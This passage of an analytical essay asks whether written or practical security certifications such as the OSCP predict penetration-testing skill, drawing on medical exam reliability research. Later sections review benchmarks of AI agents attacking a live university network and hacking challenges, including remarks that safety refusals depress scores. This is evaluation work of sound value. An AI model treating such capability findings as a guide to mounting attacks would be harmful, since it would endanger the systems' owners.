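The services now use the Cyber Test before enlistment, and *Cyber Test Development* (Koch, Trippe and colleagues, 2018) describes preparations for an adaptive version. The test's stated purpose is still to predict success in entry-level training. These studies are good evidence that written questions can identify people who will do well on a computing course, but they don't show whether the questions can identify people who will be good at breaking into or defending a network. Trainees took no practical test for comparison, so the studies also can't show which format predicts better.

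### Experienced people and hard questions

The CISSP's experience requirement rests on the assumption that people learn from their work. One experiment gives that assumption little support. For *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation, researchers hired 30 reviewers to look for security flaws in a web application's code. Neither experience nor education correlated with how well the reviewers did.

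No reviewer found all seven of the application's known flaws. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so an employer who counted reports without checking them would partly reward people for false reports.

With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience. Reading code is only part of penetration testing, and the reviewers were web developers. Still, the result fits the near-zero correlation between experience and performance that Sackett and colleagues reported for other occupations.

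Written questions don't always separate working professionals from students. For *SECURE*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) wrote questions to test language models on the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. They gave 75 of the questions to seven PhD students and seven industry professionals. The students averaged 77.3% and the professionals 72.2%.

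Some questions tested factual knowledge, such as what an attacker gains by setting up a false master device on a control network. For others, people read a technical description of a newly published flaw and judged whether a statement about it was true. They averaged 68% on these, compared with 77% and 78% on the two sets of factual questions.

The students' lead of five percentage points is easy to overinterpret, since it amounts to about four questions out of 75. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 8 points, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The questions may also have suited students, because a language model drafted them from public reference material and master's and PhD students checked them.

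Bhusal and colleagues also did not measure how well any of the 14 people did their jobs. But an employer who used these questions to choose between the two groups would have tended to favour the students, even though nothing in the result suggests that they would have been better at protecting a power station.

### Ten professionals on a live network

The study closest to measuring penetration testers at work was designed mainly to compare them with AI. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), ten security professionals and several AI agents attacked a large university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) and was in use at the time.

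Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine running Kali Linux. Lin and colleagues asked them to work for at least ten hours and to look for whatever would be most valuable to a client, without destroying anything. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

All ten people found at least one critical flaw. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed, so a client who had hired just one of them would have missed most of what the group found.

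Lin and colleagues gave points for each valid finding and added them up. A finding earned between 1 point for a minor matter and 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for how hard it was to detect and to exploit. If the participant showed that a flaw existed but didn't exploit it, a fifth of the exploitation points came off the score:

exploited: severity + detection + exploitation

verified only: severity + detection − 0.2 × exploitation

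Participant P6 had three valid findings. The first was a default password on a device for controlling other computers remotely, which earned 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points. The second was a similar device that needed no password and gave access to a Windows machine, which earned 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. The third was a workstation that let anyone view its screen over the network. P6's published total of 26.4 implies that P6 only verified this one, earning 2 + 2 − 1.6 = 2.4. Exploiting it would have earned 12 points instead and raised the total to 36.

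This choice of criterion affected the ranking. P1 came first with 111.4 points, mostly for technical difficulty. On severity alone, P4 would have led with 64 points to P1's 44. Lin and colleagues say they departed from normal practice, which favours easily exploited flaws, to reward technical skill. A client with a limited repair budget might well have preferred P4's report.

### What the certificates predicted

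An appendix lists the participants' certificates, so we can set them beside the scores:

| Participant | Certificates listed | OSCP | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | yes | 13 | 111.4 |
| P2 | 5 | no | 8 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 7 | no | 13 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 3 | yes | 7 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 1 | yes | 7 | 65.0 |
| P8 | 1 | no | 4 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 2 | no | 5 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 1 | no | 6 | 39.0 |
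| P6 | 1 | yes | 3 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 2 | yes | 3 | 25.4 |

Five of the ten participants held the OSCP, including the highest and lowest scorers. The holders averaged 59.3 and the other five averaged 63.2, a correlation of −0.07 between holding the OSCP and the score. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.58. One holder, P1, had also done a good deal of research on the network before the point at which timing began for the others. Without P1, the OSCP average drops to 46.3.

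These figures compare holders of one practical certificate, the OSCP, with holders of others, so we can't use them to judge whether practical examinations are better than written ones. The five without an OSCP all had another practical certificate, such as the Certified Red Team Operator or OffSec's web examination, the OSWE, and none of the ten listed a CISSP.

The number of certificates looks more promising. The three highest scorers each listed at least five, nobody else listed more than three, and the correlation with the score across all ten people is 0.86. There are reasons to distrust this figure: it is far higher than any in the research on other occupations, the sample is small, and the pattern was noticed after the results were in. If the correlation holds up, this may be because keen and experienced testers collect certificates, in which case taking another examination wouldn't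 make anyone a better tester.

Lin and colleagues don't make this comparison. They call certifications "reliable competence indicators" and support this with surveys of pay and hiring. In one survey, 97% of IT decision-makers said that certified staff add value, and in another, OSCP holders' salaries ranged from $63,000 to $152,000. But employers may pay more for a certificate because they believe it shows competence, and that belief isn't evidence that it does. The study's own scores are a better kind of evidence, but there are too few of them.

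### What the hacking tasks missed

The AI results are more directly relevant to practical tests. Lin and colleagues built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents and has a separate module check their findings. A version that used a mixture of models scored 95.2, higher than nine of the ten professionals. The version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.2, about the same as P8.

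They also tested GPT-5 with a simpler scaffold, CyAgent, and ran both versions on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The table adds Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison:

| Scaffold | Model | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The two GPT-5 agents were almost equal on Cybench, where their percentages match 18 and 17 successes out of 37 tasks. On the university network, one scored nearly three times as much as the other. Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than GPT-5 on Cybench with the same scaffold but slightly better on the network, though a single finding could account for that four-point gap.

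Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of its work, but doesn't give it more knowledge of security. This help matters far more when a task involves 8,000 machines than when it involves one. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going for the full ten hours that counted. A practical test can therefore miss a difference that matters at work if its tasks are too short or too tidy. The OSCP, which has six machines, could have the same problem when testing people, though nobody has checked.

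In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, but found a SQL injection flaw only with the most detailed. The harder part of the work was knowing what to look for, since the agent could exploit such flaws once it had a rough idea. The hints gave it the kind of help that a written question gives a candidate.

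Agents and people also failed at different things. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate that page properly because the agent worked by typing commands and couldn't click around a screen. On an older server, professionals gave up when their browsers wouldn't load its outdated login page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A test built around either server alone would have been misleading about who was better.

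These were 2025 models, and each live score seems to come from a single run, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The point about Cybench is more durable because it depends on the same model doing about equally well in one setting and very differently in another.

### What a proper comparison would take

Researchers could compare CISSP and OSCP holders fairly by adapting the design of *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of how language models change human penetration testing. The study gave 40 participants the same open-ended task for eight hours, each with an identical copy of the target network so they could not interfere with one another. Two experts independently rated the severity of the findings, and a third helped settle disagreements. To compare certificates, researchers would also match the holders on experience and hide their certificates from the raters.

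It would need more people, however. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number required in each group is roughly

n = 15.7/d²

where d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the better group beats a randomly chosen member of the other about 64% of the time. Detecting that would take 63 people in each group, and at the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid, the fees alone would come to $252,000. With 20 in each group, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9.

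Most CISSP holders don't break into machines for a living, so a test on an ordinary sample of CISSP and OSCP holders would probably favour the OSCP for reasons that have little to do with the exam format. The fairest version would recruit only working penetration testers, some with one certificate and some with the other. It still wouldn't cover security managers, whose performance is much harder to score in eight hours.

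## How many tasks does a practical examination need?

OSCP candidates are tested on six machines, and some of them would have got a different result on a different six. Medical educators have studied this kind of luck for decades, because they also judge people by watching them work through a few realistic cases. Their evidence comes from doctors and medical students, so it can only suggest what to expect in security.

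### One case is a poor guide to the next

In the 1960s, medical educators began using patient management problems, which simulate a case on paper. The student reads the patient's first complaint and works towards a solution, and examiners score every decision. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* reports that experts disagreed about the best way to work through a problem, and that students' scores on different problems correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2.

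If scores on two problems have a correlation of 0.2, a student who does better than another on the first problem will also do better on the second about 56% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues studied what makes an expert diagnostician. They had doctors and students think aloud while dealing with standardized patients, people trained to act out an illness. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that experts and students used the same general method. Both groups guessed at a few diagnoses early, then looked for facts to confirm or rule them out, but the experts made better guesses. Research from the same period also found that success on one case didn't predict success on another.

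Medical educators call this case specificity. The usual explanation is that diagnosis depends on knowledge of the particular illness, and a doctor who knows a lot about hearts may know little about skin. This can't be the full explanation, because *Clinical Reasoning* reports little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. Linn, in *Educational Assessment*, discussed similarly high task specificity in school tests built around complex tasks. In 1995 he, David Swanson and Geoffrey Norman warned school testers that performance in one context weakly predicts performance in others, whatever the test format.

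Penetration testing is probably not an exception. On a first attempt at the OSCP, the SpecterOps author did well on the stand-alone machines and badly on Active Directory.

### What more tasks can do

The remedy is to set more tasks, so that lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the benefit:

R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of tasks, r is the average correlation between any two of them, and R is the reliability of the total score. We can derive the formula by imagining that candidates take two different sets of k tasks. If scores on each task have a variance of 1, the total for one set has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each task adds 1 and each ordered pair of different tasks adds r. The two totals have a covariance of k²r, because there are k² ways to pair a task from one set with a task from the other. Dividing the covariance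 by the variance gives the correlation between the two totals, which is R.

With r at 0.2, six tasks give a reliability of 1.2/2, or 0.60. Ten tasks give 0.71, and 36 give 0.90. The first six tasks therefore add twice as much reliability as the next thirty.

*Assessing professional competence* (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) notes that testers often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum, and want more for a licensing examination. If scores on different tasks correlate at r = 0.2, an examination needs 16 tasks to reach 0.80.

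They also compared formats by hours of testing. One of them was the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move around a circuit of short stations and carry out a task at each, such as examining a standardized patient. The table uses the figures from a later version, van der Vleuten (2018), in *The assessment of Profesional Competence*, because the 2005 one has an apparent misprint:

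| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice paper | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| OSCE stations | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Patient management problems | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Each row comes from a single study, so small differences mean little. The figures for longer tests match what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the first hour.

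The practical stations are nearly as reliable as the multiple-choice paper. Patient management problems, a written format, are the least reliable of the three. They are long, so only a few fit in an hour. A practical examination with many short tasks can be more reliable than a written examination with a few long ones.

A multiple-choice question is a very poor measure by itself. If candidates answer 60 in an hour, a reliability of 0.62 implies that scores on two questions correlate at less than 0.03, compared with about 0.16 for two OSCE stations if each takes ten minutes. The written paper is more reliable over an hour only because it has ten times as many items.

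A longer task can also be more reliable than a short one. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, a review, describes two ways of reaching a reliability of about 0.8. One used 38 stations of four and a half minutes each, and the other used eight stations over four hours. By the formula, scores on two of the short stations would correlate at about 0.10, and scores on two of the long ones at about 0.33. The examination with long stations takes about an hour longer, but its tasks can be more like real work. Most OSCEs in the review had reliabilities of only 0.5 to 0.6.

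A candidate's score also depends partly on luck in who examines them, since some examiners are stricter than others. *The assessment of professional competence* (Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) argues that using many examiners helps in the same way as using many cases, and that even an old-fashioned oral examination can then be reliable. The OSCP has less of this problem because candidates prove most of their success with files. The score for the live presentation in TCM Security's examination depends more on the examiner.

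### Half a dozen machines

If we treat the OSCP's six machines as six equal tasks whose scores correlate at 0.2, the formula gives a reliability of 0.60. The number of machines comes from OffSec's rules, but the 0.2 is an assumption taken from medical cases. OffSec could replace it with a measured figure by correlating its candidates' scores on different machines.

The answer depends heavily on that assumption. Six tasks have a reliability of 0.40 if r is 0.1, and 0.75 if r is 0.33. The higher r is plausible, since an OSCP machine takes hours and several different steps. But the three Active Directory machines aren't separate tasks, because a candidate who gets stuck on the first may never reach the others. If we count them as one task worth 40 points and keep r at 0.2, reliability falls to about 0.47.

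If half of all candidates pass, then at a reliability of 0.60, about 30% of candidates would get the opposite result on another set of machines. At 0.90, about 14% would. Most of these candidates would be near the cut score, while a very strong candidate would probably pass on either set.

Adding machines would make the examination much longer. OffSec's advice on timing implies four to five hours for each stand-alone machine, so 16 machines would take 64 to 80 hours, and 36 would take about a week of continuous work. A certifier could set shorter tasks instead, as GIAC does, but these would leave out most of the searching.

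Van der Vleuten and colleagues recommend combining results from different times and different kinds of assessment, because "one measure is no measure". An employer can do some of this without changing the examination, for example by asking an OSCP holder for a sample report and setting another task at the interview.

A practical examination with low reliability can still be a useful predictor. With a reliability of 0.60, its validity coefficient could be as high as 0.77, the square root of 0.60, which is far above the averages for written and practical examinations in other occupations.

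### A practical examination that ended

*The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) traces the practical examination in American medicine back to 1916, when the National Board of Medical Examiners had each candidate examine three real patients. By the late 1950s, studies had found that results in the board's bedside examination depended more on the examiner than on the candidate. The board dropped it in 1964, and for the next 40 years American medical students could get a licence without a test of their clinical skills.

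Foreign graduates had to take a new practical test from 1998. In 2004, the licensing authorities introduced Step 2 Clinical Skills, a practical test for all graduates. Candidates saw 12 standardized patients, took a history, did a physical examination and wrote notes. They had to pass separately on their handling of the cases, their communication and their spoken English, as *Making the grade* describes.

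Students disliked the exam from the start. The fee was $975 at first and had reached $1,300 by 2020, or $1,600 for foreign graduates. The country had only six test sites, so many candidates also paid for flights and hotels. Those who passed learned almost nothing about their performance and got no score to show employers. In 2019, 95% of candidates from American and Canadian medical schools passed at the first attempt, according to *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*, an article from the AAMC, the association of those schools.

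Lehman and Guercio (2013), in *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, called the examination "a poor value proposition". At that time, 98% of American and Canadian candidates passed on their first attempt, and 91% of those who retook it passed. That leaves 2% × 9%, or 0.18%, who failed twice, about 32 of 17,852 candidates a year. The yearly cost came to about $636,000 for each candidate who failed twice, or more than $1.1 million with the interest on student loans.

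The calculation is correct but leaves out some benefits. A student who fails, practises and passes may become a better doctor, and others may have practised only because they knew the test was coming. Some people also avoid an examination they expect to fail. The number of foreign graduates taking the first licensing paper fell by almost two-thirds from the two years before their practical test began to the two years after. When Lehman and Guercio wrote, only 79% of the foreign graduates who took Step 2 Clinical Skills passed first time, so the test excluded more foreign graduates than Americans.

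Tsichlis and colleagues add that most Americans who failed the examination passed on their next attempt without further preparation. Case specificity may partly explain this. With twelve patients and r = 0.2, the reliability is 0.75. If the examination had a single score with that reliability and failed the bottom 2%, roughly six in ten of those who failed would pass a second sitting without having improved. Many first failures may therefore have been bad luck, which strengthens the complaint about value.

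The authorities suspended the examination in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They planned to bring back an improved version within 12 to 18 months, but on 26 January 2021 the licensing programme announced that it had given up on this plan (USMLE, 2021). In a podcast from the programme, an official of one of the sponsoring bodies said that "no one single factor" had decided the matter, and mentioned cost and perceptions of value as well as the pandemic (USMLE, 2021). The organisers had considered an online version, but it would have left out the physical examination, and they worried about internet connections, remote proctoring and equal access.

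Canada's licensing body tried to move its own practical examination online and then cancelled it too, according to *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*. Practical examinations are easier to run remotely in security than in medicine. A doctor cannot feel a patient's abdomen over a video link, but penetration testers do much of their work through a network connection, so OffSec can run its examination remotely without leaving out the main task.

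### Examination scores and patients' complaints

Before the Canadian examination ended, a large study compared doctors' written and practical scores with what happened later at work. Security has no comparable study yet. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took the practical examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators there had upheld 696 complaints from patients against these doctors, and about one doctor in six had at least one.

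The written examination had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 short clinical problems. The practical was an OSCE with 20 cases, of which only three or four tested communication. The last column below shows how much the complaint rate rose when a score fell by two standard deviations, after adjustment for the doctor's sex, specialty, province and country of training:

| Score | Reliability | Rise in complaints |
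|---|---|---|
| Written examination, overall | 0.92 | 39% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 25% |
| Written clinical decisions | 0.64 | 51% |
| Practical examination, overall | 0.77 | 19% |
| Communication | 0.41 | 38% |
| Taking histories and examining patients | 0.66 | none |
| Diagnosis and management | 0.54 | none |

The practical examination's reliability of 0.77 implies a correlation between cases of about 0.14, which fits the earlier research. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 communication cases instead of three or four. By the formula, this increase would raise the reliability of the communication score from 0.41 to about 0.7.

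Overall, the written examination predicted complaints at least as well as the practical one. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't establish that the written examination was better. But the study provides no support for assuming that the practical examination must be the better predictor because it is more realistic.

A less reliable score can still be the more useful one. The communication score was the least reliable in the table, but it predicted complaints better than the multiple-choice questions did. It also improved the prediction when Tamblyn and colleagues added it to the written decision score, so the practical examination measured something that the written problems did not.

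The written decision problems did best. Their writers had chosen points in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing practical cases the same way. For a security certifier, that would mean studying what penetration testers miss at work and building exam machines that test for those mistakes.

Complaints are an imperfect criterion because patients notice rudeness more easily than a missed diagnosis. About half of all complaints concerned attitude or communication, which favours a test of communication, much as a hands-on criterion favours a hands-on test. The study also excluded people who never got a licence, so it can't show how the weakest candidates would have done in practice.

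Evidence for the American examination was thinner. Tsichlis and colleagues found two studies by its own developers, which found a modest link between some of its scores and later ratings of young hospital doctors. The score for gathering information from patients showed no such link.

### Running an AI agent again

Researchers can wipe an AI agent's memory and give it the same task again as often as their budget allows, which no examiner can do with a person. Repeated runs are useful because an agent may take a different route each time and succeed only sometimes. But they don't replace additional tasks. On the university network, ARTEMIS couldn't operate one web page that most of the professionals used. A hundred more runs would probably have produced a hundred more failures on that page, making the score more precise but the task no more representative.

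We can separate the two kinds of luck with an invented example. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. For T tasks with n runs each, the variance of its average score is

0.09/T + 0.16/(nT)

The first part comes from the choice of tasks and the second from luck in the runs. (The 0.09 is 0.3², and the 0.16 is what remains of 0.25, the variance of a single success or failure at even odds.) Taking the square root gives the typical error:

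| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

A hundred runs spread over a hundred tasks give half the error of a hundred runs on ten tasks. With only ten tasks, the error cannot fall below 9.5 points, however many runs are added.

How much an agent's success varies between tasks has to be measured and can't be inferred from the figures for doctors. If a company only wants to know whether an agent can break into ten particular servers, repeated runs on those servers are enough, because the choice of tasks involves no luck. If it wants to know how well the agent would do on other servers, it needs more tasks. Giving two agents the same ten tasks makes the comparison fairer when some tasks are harder for both, but it doesn't help when each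 agent is good at different ones.

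## What happened when language models took these examinations?

Noever and Ciolino (2023) reported in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 100% on the OSCP. This score could be misread to mean that the model broke into six machines and wrote a report on them.

GPT-3.5 answered a quiz on the OSCP's subject rather than taking the OSCP exam itself. Every test in the paper was multiple-choice, whereas OffSec (2025) describes its certification exams as hands-on assessments without multiple-choice questions.

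Noever and Ciolino used two sets of questions. The larger had 5,197 practice questions for about 1,100 certifications, and the smaller had 940 questions for 49 tests, many with a reputation for being hard. The paper doesn't seem to list an OSCP score for the larger set, so the OSCP quiz probably came from the smaller one, which had 10 to 20 questions per test.

If so, the perfect score wasn't luck, because the chance of guessing even ten four-option questions correctly is about one in a million. But it is less clear what the questions covered. Noever and Ciolino call the smaller set "synthetic" and seem to describe using one session to propose the questions and another to answer them. If a language model wrote the quiz, the questions were probably about things that language models know.

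GPT-3.5 also passed the smaller set's tests on wine tasting, beer tasting and driving. Noever and Ciolino explain that the model relied on acquired knowledge instead of direct experience, and they call for future tests that depend less on repeating training data. The same explanation fits the OSCP result.

### Certifications with four questions

The larger set averages fewer than five questions per certification, and a score of about 70% counted as a pass. On a four-question quiz, that means three right answers. Somebody who guesses on four-option questions passes with a probability of

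4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256

or about 5%. Over 1,100 such quizzes, guessing alone would earn about 56 passes.

The paper reports passing scores in 39% of the certifications, far more than guessing would produce. But a model with a 55% chance of answering any question correctly would also pass 39% of four-question quizzes, even though its knowledge was below the pass mark in every subject. GPT-3.5 may not have been such a model, since the real quizzes vary in length and difficulty. Still, a count of passes on very short quizzes can make a mediocre candidate look well qualified.

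GPT-3.5's scores on the security quizzes varied widely, as one would expect from such short quizzes. It scored 0%, 50% and 100% on three versions of CompTIA's PenTest+. It scored 70% on the CISSP questions and 30%, little better than guessing, on those for the GPEN, GIAC's penetration testing examination. The GPEN score makes it harder to take the OSCP result as evidence that GPT-3.5 understood penetration testing.

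In 2023, Tann and colleagues gave chatbots both Cisco certification questions and capture-the-flag puzzles. Keppler and colleagues credit them with first showing that language models could pass Cisco's examinations. At the time, a person usually had to run the commands a chatbot suggested. Today's agents run commands themselves, so weak results on hacking puzzles from that year are poor evidence of what agents can do now.

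### Better questions, and more of them

CyberCertBench, the 2026 test by Keppler and colleagues, is a much more careful version of the same idea. They removed duplicate questions and checked every answer key by hand. They then gave the questions to 45 models, the newest of them from 2025. The table shows the best score on each set, along with the scores of two OpenAI models released more than two years apart:

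| Subject of the questions | Questions | Best score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco networking | 200 | 91.5% | 67.0% | 85.5% |
| Industrial security (Fortinet) | 43 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 88.4% |
| The IEC 62443 standard | 53 | 81.1% | 66.0% | 69.8% |
| Fortinet's own products | 141 | 62.4% | 51.8% | 53.2% |

The Cisco questions cover a lot of general networking, such as how to shorten an address or read a device's error counters. The Fortinet questions can require knowing which of two routing rules takes precedence in Fortinet equipment, and the IEC 62443 questions can require knowing which activities belong to a particular phase of the standard's security process. Keppler and colleagues suggest that models do worse on the Fortinet and IEC 62443 questions because their training data contains much less about one company's products or a formal standard than about general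 networking.

The models also seem to have answered from memory, as in a closed-book examination. But an engineer can look up a precedence rule in the manual, and so can an agent with web access. A score of 62.4% therefore measures what the best models remembered more than whether they could configure a Fortinet device.

Of the 45 models that took the IEC 62443 test, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored above 80%. It answered 43 of the 53 questions correctly, and 42 would have left it below 80%. The two runners-up had 41, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 39. On 53 questions, the typical error in a score near 80% is about five percentage points, or nearly three questions. With 45 models taking the test, one might score above 80% by luck, so the result doesn't show that the older Claude knew the standard better than the newer one.

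GPT-5 answered many more of the Cisco questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, 171 compared with 134, but it barely improved in two of the other three question sets. Its score rose from 73 to 75 on the Fortinet product questions and from 35 to 37 on the IEC 62443 questions. Two years of AI progress apparently did little to improve the recall of facts about Fortinet's equipment in OpenAI's models. Some of the remaining questions may also have poor answer keys, since Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may have missed errors.

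About half of the 437 questions were easy even for very small models. Keppler and colleagues gave them to three models with three or four billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and dropped every question that at least two of the three got right. This removed 109 of the 200 Cisco questions. On the harder half, the score of one of the weaker models fell by 25 percentage points, while the best models lost much less. So a high score on the full set includes many points that hardly distinguish one model from another.

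### Would an expert score 80%?

Keppler and colleagues concluded that the best models reach "human expert level" in general networking and IT security. They compared the models with the 80% pass mark, not with experts' own scores.

Keppler and colleagues applied the same 80% cut score to all four sets, although they base it on examinations like Cisco's. A cut score is set for the questions that a panel rated, so it can't simply be applied to a different collection. This collection leaves out drag-and-drop questions and questions with pictures. It also comes from websites where, as Keppler and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising. If the collection is harder than the real examinations, a certified engineer could easily score below 80%.

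There is some evidence that working professionals score lower on questions of this kind. The seven who answered Bhusal and colleagues' questions about industrial control systems averaged 72%. If that were the line for the IEC 62443 set, eight models would pass instead of one. The questions were different, so 72% isn't the right line either, but the number of models at "expert level" clearly depends a great deal on where the line is.

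The 80% line could also be too low. Engineers who configure Fortinet devices every day might get 90% of the product questions right, which would put the best model even further behind them.

Testing certified engineers on the Fortinet product set would not be very expensive. At a minute and a half per question, each engineer would need about three and a half hours. Twenty engineers would give a reasonable average score and show how much scores vary among certified people.

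### Ten websites, ten attempts each

Hands-on tests of AI avoid part of this problem, because breaking into a system is an achievement even without human results for comparison. Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI Range, a test in which ten models tried to break into ten web applications. Each model had ten attempts at every application, with a fresh copy each time.

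All the models used the same scaffold. It gave them a planning list, a command line and a tool for submitting the hidden string that proved success. A model had 100 turns to find the string and got no credit for partial progress.

Most models solved the easy challenges almost every time. Success dropped sharply at medium difficulty. On the hard challenges, Gemini 3 Pro solved two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one, and the other eight models solved none. These models date from January 2026 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

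Claude solved its hard challenge in only one of ten attempts. A candidate with a 10% chance of success will usually fail an examination that allows a single sitting. An attacker with the same chance on each attempt who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent. Whether that success rate is good or bad depends on what the test is for. It is too low for a client who wants a dependable tester, but high enough to worry a company defending the same website.

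AI Range was stricter than the OSCP in giving no partial credit, but more lenient in other ways. Models got immediate feedback on whether a string was correct, and the scoring didn't focus on the account they had to write of each attack.

Safety training made some models hesitate, even though the attacks were legitimate. A model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that can't. That may be fair for a company choosing an assistant, because a refusal doesn't help a tester, but the score understates what the model could do without its safeguards.

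Hack The Box concluded that human experts "still vastly outperform AI" in creative attacks and long-term planning. It gave no human results on these ten challenges, so the comparison is based on the company's general experience. The 80% line is likewise based on other people's examinations.

### Two models on both formats

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both took CyberCertBench and a set of hacking challenges, so we can compare the gap between the two models on each test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 66% of CyberCertBench's 437 questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 78%.

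*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports how Haiku and Sonnet performed in a capture-the-flag contest with four different scaffolds. On average, Haiku solved 14.7% of the challenges and Sonnet solved 48.5%. Sonnet therefore solved more than three times as many challenges as Haiku, whereas it answered about a sixth more of the questions correctly than Haiku did.

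Percentage scores on the two tests aren't quite comparable. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right but rarely solves a hacking challenge. This explains only part of the difference, because a hacking challenge also requires several steps in a row to succeed, so a small advantage at each step becomes a large one overall. If one model has a 90% chance of success at each of five steps and another has a 70% chance, the first will complete the challenge 59% of the time and the second 17%.

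The scaffold also mattered, but mainly for the stronger models. Sonnet 4.5 did much better with general assistants such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with scaffolds researchers had designed for hacking contests. With Claude Code, it would have placed third among the ten best human teams. Haiku did badly with all four scaffolds.

### People with chatbots, then an agent alone

RAND, a research organisation, tested people on hacking challenges before giving the same challenges to an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, commissioned the human study, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half were randomly given access to leading chatbots, and the other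 half worked without AI. Each of the three main challenges covered an attack from start to finish.

Access to AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. In general, the improvements were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused at least one request from half of the people who had access to them.

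The chatbots included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 85.5% and 91.5% on the Cisco questions in CyberCertBench. Participants therefore had help from models that would pass a written networking test, but they still couldn't complete the attacks. A novice has to know what to ask, copy commands correctly and recognise which part of a long reply matters. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, which suggests that it helped them more with starting an attack than with finishing it.

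In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. Human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

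This is strong evidence that an agent could do hands-on tasks that most people in the trial failed. The trial recruited people below expert level, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with certified penetration testers. In the comparison with professionals on the university network, one of Lin and colleagues' AI agents came second overall.

The RAND comparison also doesn't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting the model act for itself, because both changed at once. The university study suggests that letting the model act mattered, since GPT-5 found real flaws there once a scaffold let it run commands. A cleaner experiment would run the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges, or give novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

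Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. A real attacker might do the same, but in a test it gives the later model an unfair advantage. Hack The Box avoided this by starting a fresh copy of the target for every attempt.

### Has an agent taken the OSCP?

Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI agent on the OSCP, or a close copy of it, under examination conditions. OffSec's ban on chatbots rules out an official attempt. A researcher could build six similar machines and follow the rest of the rules, but the closest tests so far differ from the OSCP in important ways.

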